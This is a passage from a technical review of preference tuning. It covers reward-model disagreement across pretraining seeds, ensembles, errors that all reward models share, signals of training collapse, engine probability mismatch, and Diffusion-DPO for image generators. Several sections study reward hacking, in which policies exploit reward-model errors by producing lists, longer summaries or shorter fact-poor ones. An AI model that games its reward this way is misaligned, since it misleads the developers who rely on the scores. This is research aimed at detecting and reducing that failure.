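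The share of policies worse than the reference model fell in all six comparisons, but in three it fell by only 5 to 7 percentage points. The study reports p-values of 0.03 to 0.04 for those three, but with 80 policies per method they should be about 0.2. Unless it is a misprint, the learning rate listed for Qwen, about three billionths, is so low that the model would hardly have changed.

### Pretraining seeds matter more than fine-tuning seeds

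Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared complete reward models in *Helping or Herding?*, a year before the ten-head experiment. They pretrained the text model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the pretraining seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models per size for each task. Two of the tasks used human preferences, for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. For these, they dealt with the constant by adding a small multiple of $(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$ to the loss. This pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, so models A and B in the example above would both move towards scores of 1 and −1.

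On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. They disagreed much more when choosing between new answers. Eisenstein and colleagues had a policy write up to 64 summaries of each post and let a reward model pick the best, a method called best-of-n. Other reward models then scored the chosen summary. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter models. Its last two columns show how often two reward models picked the same summary.

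| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with another pretraining seed | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

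A reward model tends to pick answers that it overrates, so any other judge is likely to score them lower. The drop is larger when the judge has a different pretraining seed. When a reward model chose from 64 summaries, models with the same pretraining seed found 89% of the apparent gain over a single summary, while models with another seed found 76%. The gap remained in larger models with 220 million parameters, where the figures were 94% and 80%. Models fine-tuned from one base model evidently share many errors, which is another reason to think that ten heads on one frozen network understate the disagreement. The pretraining seed also affects which requests a finished model refuses, as a later section describes.

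During RLHF, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Tuning moves the policy away from the kinds of answers in the preference data and towards those that the reward model used in training scores highly. The finished policy therefore fits that one reward model, and part of its improvement disappears when another model trained on the same preferences scores its answers.

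### Ensembles

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. A common defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews three rules for combining scores from earlier work by Coste and colleagues: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance.

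Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and all five score another answer 0.8. The first answer has a mean of 1, so the mean rule prefers it. Its minimum is −3 and its mean minus one SD is −1.2, so both of the cautious rules prefer the second answer. Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules they review are special cases or approximations of one formula for $K$ reward models:

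$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

For very large $\beta$ this is the mean, and for very small $\beta$ it is the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed and there are enough of them, it is the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$. The cautious rules need reward models with a common zero. Without one, the minimum follows whichever model has the lowest constant. The mean avoids this problem because the constants average to another constant. Variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at 71% for an ensemble of five.

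Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five. The table shows a larger T5 reward model's scores for summarisation policies tuned with a strong or a weak KL penalty.

| Reward used for RLHF | 220M, strong penalty | 220M, weak penalty | 3B, strong penalty | 3B, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.40 | −1.78 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | −0.39 | −1.31 | 1.07 | 2.36 |
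| Mean of five pretraining seeds | −0.37 | −0.82 | 0.96 | 2.37 |

With the 220-million-parameter reward models, weakening the penalty caused over-optimisation and made the summaries worse. Their score fell by 1.39 points with a single reward model. An ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds reduced the drop by about a third, to 0.92, and an ensemble of five pretraining seeds reduced it by about two thirds, to 0.45. With the 3-billion-parameter models, weakening the penalty improved the summaries, and both kinds of ensemble did equally well. The results don't include standard deviations over repeated RLHF runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

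The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model, showed more over-optimisation than evaluation with the T5 judge. The choice of rule for combining the reward models' scores made little difference, and the plain mean usually performed best or close to it.

An ensemble of full reward models also multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes this as prohibitive for online RLHF with large models. It proposes a single reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward. The distance between the quantiles indicates how uncertain the score is, and the method uses this estimate to stabilise GRPO.

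### Errors that all the reward models share

Ensembles can't correct a mistake that every member makes. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After RLHF, lists appeared in about half the answers from the policy trained with the ensemble and from the policies trained with three of its members. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

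Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much shared error survives averaging. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the ensemble's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Adding models shrinks the first term, but the total never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. The models' disagreement, measured as the average variance of their scores, is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$. This disagreement shrinks as the correlation $\rho$ rises, so models that share a large error can agree closely and appear confident.

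No statistic calculated from the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or mathematics answers that a program can check. For the same reason, a penalty based on disagreement, including the variance-aware one, does not stop a policy from exploiting a shared error.

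In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an error correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own noise appears as an error shared by all four models.

Another test used school mathematics problems, whose solutions could be marked correct or incorrect. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five reward models chose among them. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensemble picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overrated its choices less. Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement and three other ways of combining the scores were no better than the mean at picking correct solutions. But only 3%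 of the generated solutions were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage over the mean.

### Uncertainty estimates for newer reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) tests four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, using Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models of up to 8 billion. The first trains several small heads on a frozen network, much as Banerjee and Gopalan did. The second trains several LoRA adapters. The third randomly switches off parts of a DPO-trained model and records how much its implied reward changes. The fourth calculates the uncertainty of a single linear head from its training data. The study rates a method higher if it gives low uncertainty to pairs it ranks correctly and high uncertainty to pairs it ranks incorrectly.

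None of the four methods was consistently the best. Model size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the network frozen did well when it was already a trained reward model, but did worse than the other two when it was a general-purpose language model. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so their uncertainty estimates were probably poorer than they needed to be.

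*RewardUQ* also warns that the arbitrary constant can inflate the SD across an ensemble, and adds the same kind of centring term to the loss as Eisenstein and colleagues do. The loss Banerjee and Gopalan describe has no such term. *RewardUQ* tunes no policies, so it is still unclear whether better estimates would reduce over-optimisation or make repeated RLHF runs more alike.

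## How is a training collapse recognised in language models, and what causes it?

Training can collapse in three ways, and a run can have one without the others. In numerical divergence, the updates grow until the loss or the weights become huge, infinite or undefined. In a loss of quality, the weights stay finite but the answers get worse, sometimes until the text is garbled. In a loss of diversity, the answers stay good but the model gives nearly the same one every time.

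Developers look for these failures in numbers that the training software logs at each step. One is token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It equals $-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and the sum covers all possible tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while one token at 97% and three at 1% each give 0.17. Another is the share of clipped updates, the fraction of tokens whose probability has moved outside PPO's clipping range since the rollout. The table shows how such signals typically behave, based partly on experiments and partly on how the signals work.

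| Signal | Numerical divergence | Loss of quality | Loss of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Jumps, sometimes to infinity | Can look normal | Looks normal |
| Gradient norm | Rises sharply | Often rises, sometimes only after the reward has fallen | Shrinks in GRPO, since identical answers have zero advantage |
| KL divergence | Rises sharply | Can stay flat | Rises slowly |
| Token entropy | Erratic | Can rise or fall | Falls early |
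| Share of clipped updates | Rises | Always zero in some set-ups | Falls, since a near-certain token can't gain much |
| Response length | Often hits the limit | Can surge or shrink before the score falls | Can stay steady |
| Held-out score | Can be normal at first | Falls | Can stay high |

### Signals that mislead

The value of the GRPO loss is a poor guide to a run's health. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every answer has equal weight and the policy hasn't changed since the rollout, the loss is zero (apart from the KL term) however good or bad the answers are. The share of clipped updates can also be uninformative. When the software makes only one update per batch and calculates the current and rollout probabilities in the same way, every ratio is exactly 1 and nothing is clipped.

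A DPO loss can also diverge while benchmark scores stay normal. The loss on a badly misranked pair roughly equals the size of its negative margin, so it has no upper limit. If 2% of pairs have a margin of −50, they alone add 1.0 to the average loss, more than the 0.69 at which training began. The model may still answer benchmark questions as well as before, because those pairs need not resemble the benchmark questions.

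The reward can also fall before other training metrics become abnormal. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes two GRPO runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. In one, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. The KL estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, and the gradient norm spiked only after the reward had begun to fall. In the other run, the reward fell to about 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss. With REINFORCE, a simpler method that makes one update per batch without clipping, the loss and gradient norm did become abnormal as the reward fell, so a warning sign that works for one method can fail for another.

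Response length may give an earlier warning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Around step 100, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The 4-billion-parameter run collapsed almost 200 steps later, around step 300. But longer answers can also reflect better reasoning, and two models are too few to establish how often a surge is harmless.

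Response length can also collapse. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on mathematics problems and kept the reference model fixed, answers became very short and the validation reward fell. They suspect that a mix of very short and very long answers during training caused this.

### How the DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability since the start of training. Because the loss depends only on this gap, all three outcomes in this example, where $\beta=0.1$, have the same loss.

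| | Log-probability of preferred answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −80 | −85 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −70 | −105 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Outcome B | −80 | −115 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Outcome C | −90 | −125 | 3 | 0.049 |

In outcome C, the preferred answer is about 22,000 times less likely than before training. Both answers have lost probability, so other answers, which nobody has judged, must have gained it. Any one long answer has a tiny probability anyway, but a fall like this across many pairs means the model is moving away from the kind of answer people preferred.

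To see why training can end up there, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l)=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

The first change minus the second is $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows. But the preferred answer loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and a cosine of 0.5. Then, in units of $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, the preferred answer changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −7.5, and the margin still grows. The preferred answer is most likely to lose probability when the two answers are similar, so that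 their gradients point in similar directions, and the rejected answer has the larger gradient. Unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients, so pushing the rejected answer down can make the problem worse.

Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal the problem because it also depends only on the margin. Developers need to log the preferred answer's log-probability separately.

Some earlier methods add a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, partly to stop that probability from falling. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this in online and semi-online DPO on mathematics problems and found no benefit, but in their runs the preferred answers hadn't become much less likely in the first place. Online training may offer some protection because, unlike offline training, it keeps using new answers from the policy. If probability moves to a bad answer, the policy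 will start to generate that answer, and the reward can then penalise it.

### Sudden divergence and Adam's epsilon

Lanchantin and colleagues also report that DPO training often diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. They don't say how many runs diverged before or after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, $\bar g$, and of its square, $\overline{g^2}$. Leaving aside a correction for the first steps, it changes the weight by

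$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}+\epsilon}$$

If the gradient is steady and much larger than $\epsilon$, the fraction is close to 1 in magnitude and the weight moves by about $\eta$, regardless of the gradient's size. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, a common default, reducing the gradient from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$ only reduces the step from $1.00\,\eta$ to $0.91\,\eta$. With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the same reduction takes the step from $0.91\,\eta$ to $0.09\,\eta$.

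This matters for DPO because each pair's gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 when the margin $m$ reaches 5. Once the model ranks most pairs correctly, it has little left to learn, and much of the remaining gradient may be noise. With a small epsilon, Adam scales this noise up to nearly full-sized steps. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this explanation.

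The formula also suggests a second way training can diverge. After a long stretch of tiny gradients, $\overline{g^2}$ is close to zero. With Adam's usual decay rates (0.9 and 0.999), a sudden gradient of size $g$ adds $0.1g$ to the numerator but only about $0.03g$ to the denominator, so the weight moves by about $3\eta$. If the large gradient persists, the step grows to about $6.5\,\eta$ within ten updates. If the gradient jumps to $10^{-5}$, an epsilon of $10^{-6}$ cuts the first step to $0.76\,\eta$. A larger epsilon slows learning, but Lanchantin and colleagues say a higher learning rate or a different gradient-clipping setting can compensate.

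### Loss of diversity and entropy collapse

Maximising a reward gives a model no reason to keep its answers varied. The KL penalty does, but often only weakly. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the probabilities of two answers satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of just 0.3 makes an answer 20 times more likely relative to the other than it was before.

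Diversity can shrink even when all good answers have the same reward. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0. Before DPO, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The researchers measured diversity by generating 10,000 answers and dividing the number of distinct names, cities or occupations by the number of valid answers. DPO reduced this diversity, and online DPO reduced it more than offline DPO.

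All valid answers received the same reward, and the exact solution would have left their relative probabilities unchanged. The loss of diversity must therefore come from the training process. Online training can reinforce this loss, because a model that generates less varied answers then learns from them. In this experiment, rewards were steadier online, even though diversity fell more. The run with the steadiest reward curve can therefore be the one losing the most diversity. Win rates can also stay high as diversity falls, since a model that always gives the same excellent answer can score very well.

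Token entropy can detect the narrowing earlier. When Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online training, entropy on mathematics problems fell substantially with both online DPO and GRPO, while average answer length stayed stable. Entropy didn't fall with offline DPO, but that measurement used answers the current model hadn't written, so it could have missed a fall. Rewarding high entropy did not reliably keep it stable.

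High entropy can also be a danger sign. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and audio as tokens, describes an "entropy explosion" during GRPO training on image understanding. Entropy kept rising, and the model began to generate garbled tokens. At the same time, the gap widened between the token probabilities computed by the program that generated the text and those computed by the program that trained the model.

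### Two engines, two probabilities

Large-scale online training usually runs the same weights in two programs, an inference engine that generates rollouts quickly and a training engine that computes gradients. The engines perform the arithmetic in different orders and sometimes at different precision, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. The difference is negligible for most tokens, but *LongCat-Next* reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in one engine and as low as 0.01 in the other.

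Let $q$ be a token's probability in the inference engine and $p$ its probability in the training engine. The policy gradient is derived for tokens sampled with probability $p$, but the inference engine samples them with probability $q$. Multiplying each token's contribution by the importance ratio $p/q$ corrects this on average. If $q$ is 0.4 and $p$ is 0.01, the token appears 40 times too often and has 40 times too much influence unless it is weighted by 0.025. If the two values are swapped, the token is rarely sampled but has a weight of 40 whenever it appears, so a single token can dominate an update.

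PPO and GRPO divide a token's current probability by its probability at the time of the rollout, but this doesn't solve the problem. The training engine often recalculates the earlier probability. Both halves of the ratio then come from the same engine, so the ratio starts at 1 even if the two engines disagree completely on a token. The KL estimates have the same flaw, which explains why they stayed flat in the first of the two collapsing GRPO runs. The second run used the inference engine's probabilities, so its ratio included the mismatch, but its gradients still came from the training engine. In a short test on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage.

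Small errors can also add up to a consistent push, called drift, that doesn't cancel out with more data, as Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) discuss in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. When tokens are sampled from $p$, the average gradient of $\log p$ is zero, so an advantage that is the same for every token has no effect on average. When they are sampled from $q$, the average gradient is $-\nabla\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Training then pulls $p$ towards $q$ at points in an answer where the expected advantage is positive, and pushes $p$ away from $q$ where it is negative.

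### Does the mismatch cause the collapse?

The best evidence that a mismatch between training and inference probabilities can cause collapse comes from VeXact, an inference engine built to match the training engine's probabilities to the last bit. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares VeXact with vLLM, a widely used engine, in REINFORCE training of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training and validation rewards rose to 0.753 and 0.534. The mismatch is the likely cause of the collapse because it was the intended difference between the runs.

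Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how training moves the weights, and suspect that it had moved them into a region where rounding errors have larger effects. In their runs, the mismatch grew along with the gradient norm, and a constant learning rate one tenth as high kept it small. They argue for a lower learning rate $\eta$ because progress shrinks in proportion to $\eta$, while the harm from noisy gradients shrinks in proportion to $\eta^2$. A tenfold cut therefore makes progress about ten times slower but reduces that harm a hundredfold.

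These accounts are compatible. A gradient error harms the model only through the updates, so either removing the error or shrinking the updates could prevent a collapse.

Li and colleagues add a second source of mismatch. To save time, some systems let the inference engine generate text with weights that are several updates old. The total error for a token then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log p_\theta-\log q=\underbrace{(\log p_\theta-\log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}})}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{(\log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}-\log q)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

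The experiments used small Qwen3 models trained on an arithmetic game, with one engine at low precision or with old weights. The numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant, but the lag grew with each update, and the biased gradients it caused led to further bad updates. Score centring removes the drift by subtracting the average gradient of $\log p$ under $q$. The table gives the accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter model after 40 steps.

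| Correction | Low-precision engine | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance ratio, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| No added mismatch | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The test had only 64 problems with eight answers each, so the difference between 43.2% and 46.5% could be sampling noise. The failure of score centring with old weights is much too large for that, and it shows that a fix for one source of mismatch may not work for the other.

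The claim that the numerical discrepancy stays constant seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results. Their inference engine received new weights after every update, so there was no lag, yet the mismatch grew. Part of this growth may be an artefact, because their formula sums the log-probabilities of all tokens in an answer and answers had become longer. But the mismatch rose sharply around step 300, long after the surge in length. Li and colleagues' runs lasted only 40 steps, which may have been too short to show a later increase.

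### Remedies for the mismatch

The simplest remedy is to multiply by the importance ratio but cap it, usually at 2, so that no token dominates. Masking goes further by dropping tokens or whole answers with extreme ratios. *LongCat-Next* also filters individual tokens. Capping and masking both leave some error uncorrected. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, capping each token's ratio prevented collapse, but most other versions of the two methods only delayed it.

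A fixed cap treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the ratio equals $p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token. When $\varepsilon=1$, the ratio is 2.55 if $p$ is 0.1 but only 1.02 if $p$ is 0.99. Their method, CIS, therefore caps the ratio at $1+2.3(1-p)$, apart from a small adjustment for near-certain tokens. They compared nine remedies on three mixture-of-experts models with three training seeds each. For some of these remedies, the table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the SD across seeds.

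| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 68.5 ± 0.3 |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| Masking (IcePop) | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

CIS has the highest average for all three models, but with three seeds its lead over IcePop isn't significant for any of them. These results also provide little evidence about preventing collapse, since training without any correction still improved the average for every model. Some corrections themselves caused a collapse. Capping the ratio at 1.13 reduced the first model's average to 8.9, with an SD of 9.2, so the damage varied greatly between seeds.

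FP16 is a 16-bit number format with about eight times the precision of BF16 but a much smaller range. Earlier work found that it made reinforcement learning more stable, but it made almost no difference in Yu and colleagues' comparison, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the FP16 run collapsed much like the BF16 run. FP16 reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them, so it may help some training recipes and only delay collapse in others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* that large gradients can overflow FP16's smaller range. They propose penalising the policy when the engines' results differ by more than a set tolerance. Penalising every difference, however small, prevented collapse but slowed learning and led to a lower final score.

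Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is to halve the learning rate at fixed intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They set the interval to about 1.8 times the number of steps before answers surge in length. For the 4-billion-parameter model, where answers surged in length at step 110, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, but 250 steps only delayed it. They chose the factor of 1.8 using only this model and the 8-billion-parameter one, so it needs testing on others.

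In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert and change the token's probability considerably. Yu and colleagues found that extreme disagreements between the training and inference engines became more common when the engines used different experts in more layers. This supports the reasoning behind routing replay, an earlier remedy that makes the training engine use the same experts as the inference engine, but they didn't test routing replay itself.

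Few runs stand behind most of these remedies.

| Remedy | Result | Training runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Adam epsilon (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Fewer sudden DPO divergences | Not given |
| Bit-identical engines (VeXact) | No collapse | 3 for GRPO at 1.7B, 1 at 30B |
| Capped ratio plus rejection of whole answers (tested against VeXact) | Reward close to VeXact's | 1 |
| Learning-rate decay (Zhang and colleagues) | No collapse at 4B or 8B | No repeats reported |
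| FP16 (Zhang and colleagues) | Collapse | No repeats reported |
| FP16, capping, masking and CIS (Yu and colleagues) | Gains from none to about 4 points | 3 |
| Score centring and capped ratio (Li and colleagues) | Depends on the source of mismatch | 3, of 40 steps each |

Even three runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 63%. The evidence for VeXact is stronger than its run count alone would provide, because it also stayed more stable with another training method, a second dataset and a Llama model. The evidence for the learning-rate schedule is limited to two sizes of Qwen3.

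### Do these results apply to preference rewards?

Nearly all the evidence on mismatch comes from training with verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics. The mismatch should occur with any reward, because the engines compute different probabilities before anything scores the answer. It should matter less for DPO, whose loss contains no importance ratio and doesn't require the answers to come from the current policy. Offline DPO generates no text during training.

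The risk of collapse could be higher or lower for PPO and GRPO with a reward model than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used no KL penalty, whereas RLHF usually has one, which may keep the policy from drifting as far. Chat answers are also often shorter than mathematical reasoning, which leaves less room for errors to build up. Zhang and colleagues show theoretically that the maximum possible gradient error grows with the square of the answer's length. However, GRPO can magnify small errors in a reward model's scores, which adds noise to the gradient.

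Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in two experiments, one on mathematics problems and one with a reward model. Entropy fell less with the reward model. But semi-online DPO that updated the generating model every 100 steps was too unstable with the reward model, although it worked well on mathematics. The experiments used different hyperparameters, so the type of reward may not explain the difference in stability.

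Loss of quality is also harder to notice with a reward model, because over-optimisation can hide it. Developers therefore need a separate measure of quality to detect the collapse. On mathematics problems, by contrast, a collapsing policy gives more wrong answers, so its reward falls.

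## How do preference-tuned image generators collapse?

During preference tuning, an image generator's reward can rise while its images get worse. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of this over-optimisation: semantic collapse, where the images stop showing recognisable content from the prompt, and diversity collapse, where they become too similar to each other.

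Kang and colleagues detect semantic collapse with scoring models such as ImageReward, which learned from human preferences how well an image suits its prompt. For diversity collapse, they generate $N$ images and average the distance $d$ over all pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

The diversity score $D$ is the average distance between pairs of generated images, measured with LPIPS or DreamSim. LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each image, while DreamSim compares features from a model trained to match human judgements of similarity. If all the images are identical, $D$ is zero. But $D$ can miss a partial collapse, because a model that produces two very different templates about equally often still scores about half the distance between them. Images full of random artefacts can also be far apart, so $D$ is hard to interpret without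 a quality score.

### Denoising and preferences

Most of today's image generators are diffusion models. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the prompt. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, usually over 10 to 50 steps. Flow models such as FLUX.1-dev instead predict a direction from noise to image, but they also generate images step by step.

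Diffusion-DPO replaces the log-probabilities in the DPO loss with denoising errors. For each image in a preference pair, training adds noise and calculates

$$L=\tfrac12\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\|^2-\tfrac12\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}-\epsilon\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the policy's prediction of the noise and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. $L$ is negative if the policy denoises the image better than the reference model does. With $L^w$ for the preferred image (the winner) and $L^l$ for the rejected one (the loser), the loss is $-\log\sigma(-\beta(L^w-L^l))$.

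Policy-gradient methods treat each denoising step as an action, much as PPO treats each token of an answer. A reward model scores only the finished image, and every step that produced it gets the same advantage. Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) was an early example, and DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are newer methods based on GRPO.

These methods need a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, because a deterministic step gives them no alternatives to learn from. Users often get images from a deterministic sampler, in which only the starting noise is random. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, found that most of the improvement remains with the deterministic sampler. DDPO raised the average ImageReward score from 0.32 to 0.92 with the noisy sampler and to 0.84 with the deterministic one.

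### When the winner gets worse too

Like the DPO loss for text, the Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so it can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, observed this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has about 0.9 billion parameters. Over 2,000 training steps, the gap widened as intended, but the errors on both winners and losers gradually rose, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. The winner's error also rose with DMPO, a variant of Diffusion-DPO, but not with DSPO, which gives the winner more weight as training goes on.

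Their remedy is to limit how strongly the loser can influence each update. If the loser's gradient has weight $\lambda$, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the winner's error by about

$$\Delta L^w\approx-\eta\left(\|\nabla L^w\|^2-\lambda\,\nabla L^w\cdot\nabla L^l\right)$$

The error grows if $\lambda$ exceeds $\|\nabla L^w\|^2/(\nabla L^w\cdot\nabla L^l)$. Calculating this limit from the gradients of all the weights would make each step 72% slower, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the network's output, $g^w$ and $g^l$, which are just the errors in the predicted noise:

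$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}$$

The method keeps $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ between 0 and 1, and sets it to 1 when $g^w\cdot g^l$ is zero or negative, because the loser's gradient then does not harm the winner. The constant $\mu$ is a safety margin for error in the approximation. The method adds about one second to a step of 183 seconds.

The limit only approximately prevents an update from raising the error on the winner. Its derivation assumes small steps, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and covers one pair at a time. Each real update averages over 2,048 pairs, so it can still raise the error on some winners.

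The safeguard substantially changed the automatic scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPS v2 is another scoring model trained on human preferences, and the aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPS v2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.270 | −0.05 | 5.49 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.274 | 0.17 | 5.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.283 | 0.62 | 5.87 |
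| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.284 | 0.66 | 5.79 |

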